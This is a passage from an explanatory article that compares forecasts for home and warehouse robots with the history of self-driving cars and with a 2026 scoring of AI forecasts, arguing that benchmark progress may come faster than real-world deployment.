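Self-driving cars fit this rule. Google's project, which became Waymo, had cars on public roads in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Agility fits fairly well too. It came out of a university laboratory in 2015 and signed its first multi-year warehouse contract with the logistics company GXO in 2024.

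There are exceptions. Brooks himself writes that his company's warehouse robots use a system of wheels that didn't exist anywhere two years earlier. Vision-language-action models also moved quickly from RT-2, which made them well known in 2023, to π0.6, which was folding customers' laundry by early 2026. Brooks could reply that a robot with remote helpers isn't yet working by itself. If so, his rule, counted from RT-2, points to about 2033, close to the earliest date Holson now gives for home robots. But that date shifts by years depending on the starting point and how much help a "deployed" robot may have, so the rule is useful only for rough estimates.

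Understanding AI quotes two roboticists, Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who think robot manipulation now feels the way self-driving did in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016, Ford promised a mass-produced car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. A decade later, Waymo operates in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

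The technology did work, and Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do within the areas where they operate. The forecasters underestimated the number of rare situations on real roads and the work of building and maintaining fleets and overcoming legal resistance. Robots in homes will meet at least as many rare situations and, unlike cars, they have to touch things.

In other ways, robots are easier to deploy than driverless cars. A laundry robot that needs help can put down a shirt and wait until a remote helper is free, which a car on a motorway can't do. A badly folded shirt takes someone a minute to refold, so a robot can be worth using long before it is as reliable as a driverless car must be. This favours early use in laundries and warehouses. The advantage is much smaller for a legged robot in a home with small children, where a fall could do serious harm.

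### Whether the sceptics are repeating a mistake

People who doubted AI progress have recently been wrong more often than enthusiasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

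Some of this probably carries over to what robots can do in tests. Holson's surprise over his first list follows the same pattern as the errors Todd found. Robots also benefit from progress in general models. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate with real robot arms. A forecast of slow improvement on robot benchmarks now depends partly on slow progress in the general models that forecasters have already underestimated.

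The evidence is much weaker for robots in use. OpenAI can offer a finished model to millions of customers at once over the internet, but a robot company has to build each machine, install it, adapt it to the site and repair it. At the rate Todd gives for July, OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in as much revenue in about 55 seconds as Agility does in half a year. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI software, but the leaders who forecast driverless cars and working Optimus robots have missed their dates, by years in the case of the cars.

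Todd's lesson is therefore a reason to expect good results in robot tests sooner than seems natural, but not to move the date for millions of working robots forward by the same amount. The gap between the two could narrow if better models made installation cheaper. According to Understanding AI, the purchase price of a robot has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work, and much of the rest goes on set-up that a more general model might not need. Galbot already needs only five minutes of training for each new product. Even a robot that needed none could still have a motor that overheats or a cable that works loose, and those repairs would take as long as they do now.
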